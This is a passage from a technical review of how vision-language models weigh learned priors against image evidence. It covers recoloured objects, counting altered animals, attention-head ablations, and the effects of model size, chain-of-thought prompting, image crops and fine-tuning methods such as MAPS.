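Experiments with colour give very different results. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Visual CounterFact from pictures of objects with a well-known colour, such as strawberries, on white backgrounds. They changed the hue of each object but kept its texture and shading. The dataset has 575 pairs of ordinary and recoloured pictures, and 877 pairs that alter relative size, for example by making a fly bigger than a strawberry.

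Three models with about 7 billion parameters each were asked two kinds of question: "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The table shows percentage accuracy on the colour questions.

| Model | "This", ordinary picture | "This", recoloured picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
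| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

When the question was about "this" strawberry, recolouring it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 4.2 points. Many of the remaining errors were between similar shades, such as gold and yellow. The models did much worse when asked about strawberries in general, because they often gave the colour in the picture. This is the opposite of the error that VLind-Bench measures, since here the models rely on the picture when they should use what they have learned.

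Golovanevsky and colleagues also converted the model's internal state after each layer into words, as if that layer were the last. When LLaVA-NeXT was asked about the colour of most strawberries, the usual colour became more likely in the middle and later layers before the visible colour overtook it. The more likely answer switched in 58% of colour items for LLaVA-NeXT, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro, so the researchers' description of a competition that the picture often wins mainly fits LLaVA-NeXT.

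They also changed a model's answers directly by calculating the average difference between its internal states for the "this" and "most" questions, then adding that difference to its state as it answered. This switched an average of 92.5% of colour answers from the usual colour to the visible one. Subtracting the difference switched only 46% to 57% of answers the other way. Apparently, it is harder to switch a model from following the picture to relying on what it has learned than the reverse.

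### Finding the heads that carry the usual answer

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible, using 467 of the recoloured objects and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. The models correctly named the colour of the object in the picture at least 86% of the time. When asked for the object's usual colour instead, such as the usual colour of a strawberry when shown a blue one, they were right only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time.

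For each object, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They showed the model the blue strawberry, asked "What color is this strawberry here?" and saved its internal states.
2. They showed it the same picture and asked "What color is a strawberry usually?"
3. They repeated the second run, but replaced the output of one component with the output they had saved from the first.
4. They checked whether the answer moved from "red" towards "blue".

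They also copied states in the other direction, from the "usually" run to the "this" run. In both cases, they changed only the states at the last token. They measured the effect with a restoration score:

R = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

D is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". The source run supplies the copied state and the target run receives it. Suppose D is 3 in the target run ("usually") and −5 in the source run ("this"). If copying one component from the source run lowers D in the target run from 3 to −1, then R = (−1 − 3) / (−5 − 3) = 0.5, so that component accounts for half the difference between the runs. An R of 0 would mean the copy had no effect.

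The researchers copied the model's whole state at one layer after another and found that the decision forms mostly in the second half of the network. They then tested individual heads and singled out the 2.5% to 4.8% whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the average along the main direction of variation. The small percentage is partly a result of this rule, because about 5% of values in a normal distribution lie that far out, so the effect of removing the heads is more informative than their number.

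Most of these heads were "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards that of the run they came from. Lietzow and colleagues set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero and asked the questions again. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Items used (of 467) | Heads removed | "Usually" answers changed | "This" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
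| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered with the colour shown in the image, whichever question they received. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that VLMs follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with prior knowledge.

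The heads work differently across models. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, they shifted attention away from the image when the question was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, attention to the image hardly changed, even though removing the heads had the largest effects there. Measuring attention alone, as in the first part of the *CounterCount* experiment, would have missed PaliGemma's mechanism.

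### How far the default goes

Lietzow and colleagues kept only the items for which a model gave the visible colour when asked about "this" object and the usual colour when asked what is usual. This left 16% to 45% of the items, depending on the model. It also excluded every case in which a model gave the usual colour when asked about the picture, which is the error that most benchmarks for language priors try to measure. Lietzow and colleagues say that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' patching study covers such cases.

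Another difficulty is that the two runs used the same picture but different questions, so the heads may carry the instruction in the word "usually" rather than the knowledge that strawberries are red. Removing the heads could make the model answer as if the word were missing, which would produce the same results.

As a check, the researchers kept the question the same and changed the picture instead. Removing the promoting heads they found this way changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about visible colour. They conclude that reliance on the picture is more robust, because this is well below the 68% to 96% of "usually" answers that changed in the main experiment. But for three of the five models, removing the heads found in this check changed more answers about visible colour than about usual colour. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the figures were 40.6% and 1.4%. The claim of a visual default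 therefore depends partly on how the researchers choose the heads.

A small additional test used images from WHOOPS!, such as one of a snowplow clearing sand, with 17 to 33 usable items per model. Removing the promoting heads changed 38% to 59% of the answers about what is usual and 4% to 14% of those about the picture. This is some evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to colour, but the test had no category for counting. The models were also small, and larger ones may work differently.

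The two colour studies disagree about which answer forms first. Golovanevsky and colleagues found signs of the usual colour before the visible one. Lietzow and colleagues found that copying from the "this" run changed half the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying in the other direction, and inferred that visual information appears earlier. Neither method settles the order. Converting a state into words can miss information that is not yet in a form the last layer can read. After an early patch, later layers can still draw on the image and the original question, so the delay may reflect how easily they undo the patch.

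### Why colour and counting results differ

Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave the visible colour of recoloured objects at least 86% of the time in Lietzow and colleagues' study, but it correctly counted the legs of altered animals only 0.18% of the time in Vo and colleagues' study. The difference can't come from using different models, since both results are for the same one, or from asking what such objects usually look like, since both questions were about the object in the picture.

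This is probably because colour is easier to extract. A blue strawberry is blue nearly all over, so many visual tokens carry its colour, and in these pictures it has a white background. An extra leg covers a small area, and the model has to separate it from the other legs and include it in the count. The size comparisons in Visual CounterFact fall somewhere in between, since the model has to compare two objects. The three models got 82% to 94% of the altered comparisons right, but each comparison has only two likely answers.

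Priors about colour may also be weaker, like those about chimneys in *CounterCount*, because unripe strawberries are green or white, whereas five-legged dogs are extremely rare in text and photographs.

These two explanations can work together. Barua and colleagues' formula for conflicts between text and images adds the evidence from each source to a prior. Suppose the prior favours the usual answer with log-odds of 4 for both colour and legs. If the picture provides evidence of 8 for the unusual colour, that colour leads by 4, which is a probability of about 98%. If it provides evidence of only 2 for the extra leg, the usual count leads by 2, which is a probability of about 88%. The model would then reliably report blue strawberries but rarely report five-legged dogs. However, Barua and colleagues tested the formula on conflicting texts, and it may not work the same way for learned knowledge.

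This would also mean that counting errors involve more than detecting the leg and then ignoring it. The rectangles and Fu and colleagues' matching tasks show that models can fail to use information in their vectors even when no prior conflicts with it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) examined models that keep the same answer after someone alters an optical illusion. Besides language priors, it lists tangled visual representations, low image resolution and training that never taught models to change their answers when the image changes as explanations. Any of these could make counting hard even for a model whose encoder passes a probe test.

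Applying Lietzow and colleagues' ablation to the counting pictures would help to separate these explanations. If a model answered "five" for the five-legged dog after the heads were removed, the right count must have been available before the ablation. If it still answered "four" or gave varying numbers, it probably never had the count in a usable form. A second test could show the same dog and ask how many legs dogs usually have. Models that register the extra leg might sometimes answer "five", just as they call strawberries blue.

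### When the picture is not enough

Relying more on the image would not always improve a model's answers. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LanP*, argue that VLMs also need priors for scenes where the image gives too little information. They tested 25 models on 340 questions about 170 images. When objects were partly hidden, many of the models, including GPT-4 Turbo, were right less than half the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models' priors are too weak to help.

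The low scores may have a cause other than a weak prior, which would be more likely to produce guesses. *CounterCount* lists the questions as having two possible answers in its comparison of benchmarks, so guessing should give about 50% if the answers are balanced and each question is scored separately. Models may score lower because they tend to deny that a half-hidden object is there, or because the scoring rule requires several right answers at once.

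The general argument is still sound. Ma and colleagues cite 2026 work by Han and others that found priors useful for high-level reasoning but often misleading when the task depends on perception. The same prior can help or mislead on the same question, depending on the picture. If only three of a dog's legs are visible, the right answer to how many legs it has is "four" if a post hides the other leg and "three" if the dog has lost it. A benchmark that contained both pictures would reward a model for using the prior only when the picture leaves the answer open. VLMBias and *CounterCount* can't do this, because the usual count is wrong for every altered animal they contain.

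## Whether size, reasoning, tools and training change the results

A model may give the usual answer because a strong prior outweighs weak visual evidence. If so, a larger model, time to reason, a closer view or further training could each change the outcome. Researchers have tried all four, often with conflicting results.

The table compares five benchmarks, including PriVE-Bench, which *Seeing What Is Actually There* introduced to test whether crops and enlarged views help. PriVE-Bench covers missing parts, counting, logos, common objects and brain scans, and its prompts state the usual fact before asking about the picture. Numbers with a plus or minus sign are changes in percentage points. They refer to the pipeline score for VLind-Bench and to accuracy on unusual pictures for the other benchmarks.

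| Benchmark | Larger models | Reasoning and cues | Tools and extra views | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLind-Bench | Usually better | Reasoning: +14.2 for one model, −30.6 for another | – | Models trained on human corrections do well |
| ViSiP-Bench | Better | Reasoning: −8.2 | – | MAPS: +7.7 |
| VLMBias | More biased, about as accurate | Helpful prompts: +1.9 and +2.7 | +1.9 | Models trained to count: 36.0%, others: 17.1% |
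| CounterCount | Better, except Gemma 3 | Reasoning: +3.8; warning: +4.3 | – | – |
| PriVE-Bench | Better in two of three families | – | Two closed models: +4 to +12; six open models: about −3 on average | – |

### Larger models

Lee and colleagues concluded from VLind-Bench that larger models rely less on priors. The InstructBLIP results support this, although few items counted toward the smaller model's score. In LLaVA-NeXT, however, the 34B model scored higher (61.1) than the 72B model (58.6). This comparison is a poor test of size, because the two models contain different language models and were scored on different items. On plain accuracy, the larger model is slightly ahead.

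Ma and colleagues' results on ViSiP-Bench contradict their claims that prior adherence does not improve with scale and that larger models do worse in some categories. The prior adherence rate (PAR) fell from 51.5% to 30.0% between the 2B and 38B versions of InternVL3.5, and from 63.2% to 37.0% between the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. In all six open families, it fell with size in every category. The only exception in the overall figures is InternVL3, which had a PAR of 36.8% at 38B and 37.0% at 78B, though its accuracy rose by almost five points. A fairer conclusion is that larger models adhere to priors less but still do so often. Newer models are not always better. Qwen3.5-9B had a PAR of 51.2%, compared with 42.7% for the older Qwen3-VL-8B.

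Another of their results fits the pessimistic reading better. Larger models had more items with a very high visual information gain, but the share with a very low gain did not shrink, and in some families it rose. Ma and colleagues call this polarization and conclude that large models rely heavily on either the image or their priors. Larger models may also just give more extreme probabilities, which would make high gains higher and low gains lower without changing many answers.

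On VLMBias, Vo and colleagues found that larger models were more biased. The bias rate rose from 59.0% for Pixtral 12B to 72.3% for the 124B Pixtral Large, and from 52.6% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 67.9% for the 72B version. They suggest that larger models have memorized more of the associations that mislead them. But accuracy changed by less than three points in each pair, up for Pixtral and down for Qwen. The kind of error changed more. When the larger models were wrong, they more often gave the expected number, and other wrong answers fell from 29% to 14% of all answers for Pixtral and from 31% to 18% for Qwen. That could happen if the larger models recognized the subjects more reliably but were no better at counting the parts.

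The same two Qwen2.5-VL models improved from 34.5% to 54.9% accuracy on ViSiP-Bench, so the disagreement comes from the tests and not from the choice of models. ViSiP-Bench is multiple choice with four options, and many of its questions need only a general grasp of the scene. Most VLMBias questions require an exact count of similar parts, which are often small or close together.

Counting can improve with size too. In most of the open families in *CounterCount*, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and less biased. The counts in *CounterCount* are mostly small, so a better encoder or language model may help more. Even on VLMBias, bias does not rise with size in every family. In Molmo, a family of VLMs trained to point at objects, the bias rate fell from 32.8% at 7B to 23.9% at 72B.

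Gemma 3 got worse with size on both *CounterCount* and PriVE-Bench. On PriVE-Bench, the 12B model scored 39.7% on altered pictures and the 27B model 30.5%, but without the brain scans they averaged 33.0% and 33.3%. The 12B model got 66.8% of the altered scans right but only 31.1% of the unaltered ones, so it may have tended to report a mismatch whatever the scan showed. If so, its high score on the altered scans is weak evidence that it uses the image.

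Larger models did no better on the counting part of PriVE-Bench. Accuracy fell with size from 14.8% to 13.0% for Qwen3-VL and from 5.1% to 4.0% for InternVL3.5, and more sharply for Gemma 3. Yet Qwen3-VL improved with size on *CounterCount*. PriVE-Bench's prompts state the usual fact, which could explain the difference if larger models give more weight to what is in the prompt. Running the same questions without that statement would test this.

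### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. On VLind-Bench, it raised LLaVA-NeXT 72B's language prior score from 58.6 to 72.8 and lowered OmniLMM's from 81.4 to 50.8. Two models are too few to show which result is typical. OmniLMM is much smaller and may reason less well, and one bad step can make it fail because a model must judge both statements correctly to pass. Some of the drop could also come from answers that no longer fit the required format.

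Ma and colleagues tried chain-of-thought on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on the filtered items fell from 51.3% to 43.1%, and PAR rose from 42.7% to 47.7%. They conclude that reasoning amplifies prior adherence, and cite a finding by Xu and others that long reasoning reduces attention to the image. The rise in PAR can explain about five of the eight points of accuracy lost. The other three came from an increase in wrong answers that differed from the model's blank answer.

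Models did better on *CounterCount* with their built-in thinking mode turned on. The researchers tested a small and a large version of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, allowing up to 16,384 tokens per response. Average accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points with answer options and 4.6 without them. The bias rate fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points, so most of the gain seems to come from correct answers replacing canonical ones. The researchers also switched from always taking the most likely token to random sampling, and ran the test only once. The average gain is probably real, but the results for single models are less certain.

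Comparing different models is less informative. In VLMBias, the three main models that could reason averaged 18.3% accuracy, compared with 15.2% for the two that could not. The entire advantage came from chess and xiangqi boards, where all three reasoning models scored above 26% and the other two below 10%. Without the boards, the reasoning models averaged 15.0% and the others 16.3%. A model can check a chessboard square by square because the starting position is easy to describe in words, but it is harder to check a dog's legs that way.

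Vo and colleagues also found that the accuracy of Grok 4, o3 and o4-mini rose with the number of reasoning tokens to a peak of about 40%, then fell. They attribute the decline to "overthinking". But the models set their own reasoning length, and they may have reasoned longest about the questions that were hardest for them. Accuracy would then be lower where reasoning was longest, even if the extra reasoning helped.

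The mix of subjects could produce a similar curve. In a version of the test with tools, o4-mini spent an average of 2.3 seconds on optical illusions and about 16.6 seconds on chess pieces and patterned grids each. It got 51% of the chess questions right but only 18% of the grid questions. The accuracy of a group of slow answers could therefore depend on how many came from each subject. Giving a model the same questions with several fixed reasoning budgets would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of subject.

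The bias rate kept falling as reasoning grew longer, even where accuracy also fell. On those questions, the models replaced the canonical answer with other wrong answers. A lower bias rate is a poor measure of progress there, because the models became less predictable without getting better at reading the image.

### Warnings, examples and hints

*CounterCount* tested whether models count more accurately when they are told that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they see. With this warning, average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures changed little, which suggests that the models weren't simply choosing unusual numbers, since that would have lowered it. People scored 97.5% without the warning and 97.8% with it.

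Similar instructions had less effect on VLMBias, where telling models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7. On ViSiP-Bench, an instruction to focus on the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 1.7 points. The lack of such instructions is evidently not the only reason models rely on prior knowledge.

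Vo and colleagues then gave two models worked examples of animals with ordinary and extra legs. In a stronger version, they told the models that the leg counts were verified and hinted that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. The table shows the results for altered animals, in percent.

| | o4-mini, accuracy | o4-mini, bias rate | GPT-4.1, accuracy | GPT-4.1, bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
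| No examples | 0.2 | 97.3 | 9.5 | 79.7 |
| Examples | 1.8 | 80.5 | 25.3 | 70.7 |
| Verified examples | 2.6 | 77.9 | 23.8 | 72.5 |
| Verified examples and hint | 8.3 | 13.0 | 60.8 | 30.4 |

GPT-4.1's rise to 60.8% does not show that it counted the legs. One example had five legs, three-quarters of the test animals were five-legged mammals, and the hint ruled out the usual number, so a model could answer "five" for every mammal without counting. Giving the same hint with ordinary animals, for which it is false, would have shown whether the model did this.

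With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number, but about 79% of its answers were other wrong numbers. Part of the problem was that some of its replies questioned whether the labels on the examples were correct. Still, weakening the prior was not enough for this model to find the right number reliably in these pictures.

### Crops, enlargements and tools

If a model misses an altered part because the part is small, a closer view should help. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini through the API, without tools, with o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could run code to crop and enlarge images. On the same set of large images, accuracy was 23.2% without tools and 25.1% with them. The paper also reports a gain of 4.8 points, but that figure compares results with tools on large images to results without tools on images of all sizes.

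The model used tools on only about 30% of the questions. When it did, its average accuracy was 51.6%. Vo and colleagues conclude that tools are highly effective but that overconfidence keeps the model from using them. But the model chose when to use tools, so it may have used them on questions where a crop was likely to help. Tools may also have limited value for the animal questions, since the model used tools on about 40% of those questions and still got only 8.3% of them right.

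PriVE-Bench avoids the problem of choice by giving every model the same ready-made views. It has 722 original pictures and 1,469 altered versions:

- 160 objects with a part missing
- 256 animals or objects with a changed count
- 455 fashion items with altered logos or patterns
- 348 common objects with an unusual feature, such as a different colour
- 250 brain scans in which the tumour area comes from another type of scan of the same patient

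The brain scans test whether a model notices that the tumour area does not match its surroundings, not whether it can make a diagnosis. The researchers asked yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions, and turned reasoning off where they could. They then repeated the questions about altered pictures with three kinds of extra visual evidence: the original picture beside the altered one, a crop of the altered area, and an enlarged view of that area alongside the full picture. The first three columns of numbers below are percentages, and the others are changes in accuracy in percentage points.

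| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Bias rate, altered | With original beside it | With crop | With enlarged view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | +7.8 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | +0.7 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 | +10.1 | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 | +9.5 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 68.6 | +4.4 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
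| InternVL3.5 38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | +4.0 | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 | −8.0 | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | +11.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

Crops and enlarged views helped the two closed models but not most of the open ones. The views contained no labels or answers, so the closed models plausibly improved because they could see visual detail better. The open models' losses are harder to explain. General trouble with extra images is probably not the main cause, because five of the six improved when given the original picture as a second image. But with the original picture, a model can also see that something has changed, which it cannot see from a crop.

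The effect of adding a crop or an enlarged view depended on the type of question. Averaged over all models, a crop raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points. An enlarged view raised accuracy on brain scans by 5.3 points and lowered the bias rate by 10.5 points, so about half of the canonical answers that models abandoned became unclear or off-target instead of correct. On counting, even the better of the two views lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. An enlarged view shows some parts twice, in the full picture and in the panel, and a model that counted both would get the wrong total.

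Showing the original picture also had an uneven effect, raising average accuracy by 8 to 13 points in four domains but lowering it by 17 points for missing parts. The researchers suggest that seeing the complete object strengthens the prior. A model might also confuse the two pictures, attributing a part it finds in the original to the altered one.

The researchers placed the views around the altered area, so the models did not have to decide where to look. The results therefore do not measure how well a model would use tools by itself. Average accuracy was also only 53% on the unaltered scans and 66% on the unaltered fashion items, so some errors on the altered versions probably have little to do with priors.

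### Further training

RLHF-V is one of several methods that train a model to prefer answers that match the picture. People correct the false parts of the model's image descriptions, and the model learns to prefer the corrected text. Lee and colleagues credit this method for the good VLind-Bench scores of OmniLMM 12B and MiniCPM-V-2, which both beat the much larger LLaVA-NeXT 72B. The models also differ in their encoders, language models and other training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF-V.

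RLAIF-V is a training method that uses feedback from AI models instead of people. The version of LLaVA-1.5 7B trained this way did much better on the language prior test than on the easier perception test, so some of its gain may come from a change in its tendency to answer "True". Luo and colleagues, who made ViLP, used training that depends more directly on the image. They gave the model the same question and answer with an intact picture and with a damaged or edited one, and trained it to favour the intact picture. This improved the open models they trained, though learning to detect damage is not quite the same as learning to rely on an unusual detail.

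Ma and colleagues propose a method called MAPS that uses no pictures at all:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a question with ten possible answers for each of many common expectations.
2. The target model answers without a picture, and the researchers keep the expectations for which it gives one answer a probability above 90%.
3. Claude writes 20 sentences about rare but real exceptions to each of those expectations.
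4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the sentences.

They compared MAPS on Qwen3-VL-8B with two other methods that discourage answers based on priors. "Post-hoc" penalizes answers that the model favours when the image is empty, and NaPO is the noise-aware preference training that also raised LLaVA's VLind-Bench score. The last two columns show general visual benchmarks, and all figures except the number of blank answers are percentages.

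| Training | PAR | Filtered accuracy | Right without the picture (of 4,500) | MMMU-Pro | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 51.3 | 147 | 55.9 | 70.9 |
| Post-hoc | 32.1 | 61.9 | 385 | 41.9 | 56.2 |
| NaPO | 37.1 | 57.3 | 209 | 49.5 | 66.5 |
| MAPS, 90% threshold | 35.1 | 59.0 | 154 | 56.8 | 69.3 |
| MAPS, 50% threshold | 33.1 | 60.9 | 218 | 50.9 | 63.8 |

Post-hoc training reduced PAR most but seriously harmed performance elsewhere. MAPS with the 90% threshold reduced PAR nearly as much and changed the general scores little. It also lowered PAR by 3.4 to 8.1 points in six other models. The lower threshold reduced PAR further, although the paper describes it as suboptimal on ViSiP-Bench, but it lowered scores on the general benchmarks by five to seven points. Selecting only strong priors therefore seems useful mainly because it protects other abilities.

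MAPS trains only on sentences, so it is unlikely to have improved the model's vision. It probably made unusual answers more plausible, so the same visual evidence could outweigh the prior more often. The model still got almost nothing right without the picture, which shows that it had not simply learned to choose unusual answers.

A more serious concern is that the training sentences may describe exceptions that also appear in the test. Claude wrote both the training sentences and the situations on which the benchmark's pictures are based. Ma and colleagues told it to keep the two sets separate, but it may not have done so fully, and a model trained on a sentence about pink dolphins would more easily accept a picture of one. Testing MAPS on VLMBias would help, because VLMBias includes pictures of things like five-legged pumas, which sentences about rare but real things are unlikely to mention.

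Training models to count produced the largest gains on VLMBias. Molmo 7B, Molmo 72B and Moondream-2B averaged 36.0% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for the five main models, and their bias rate was less than half as high. These models learned to mark each object's position, so they can count without relying on the usual number. When Molmo 72B pointed at the legs of altered animals, it was right 90% of the time.

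That figure could again reflect which questions led a model to point. Comparing the two wordings of the question is more reliable, because every picture came with both. The Molmo models pointed in 39% of their answers to questions like "How many legs does this animal have?" and in 63% when told to "count" instead. Their accuracy rose from 29.5% to 45.3%. The same change of wording raised the average accuracy of the five main models by only 1.2 points. This is good evidence that pointing helped, though the word "count" may also have encouraged more careful answers in other ways.

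Training models to count did not help with every kind of question. On the patterned grids, where a model must first find the right cell, the three counting-trained models averaged 6%, compared with 22% for the main five. Moondream also answered fewer than 2% of the game-board questions correctly, while the Molmo models answered more than half correctly. Training a model to point at legs or stars can lead it to count them instead of recalling a number, but only for things it has learned to locate.
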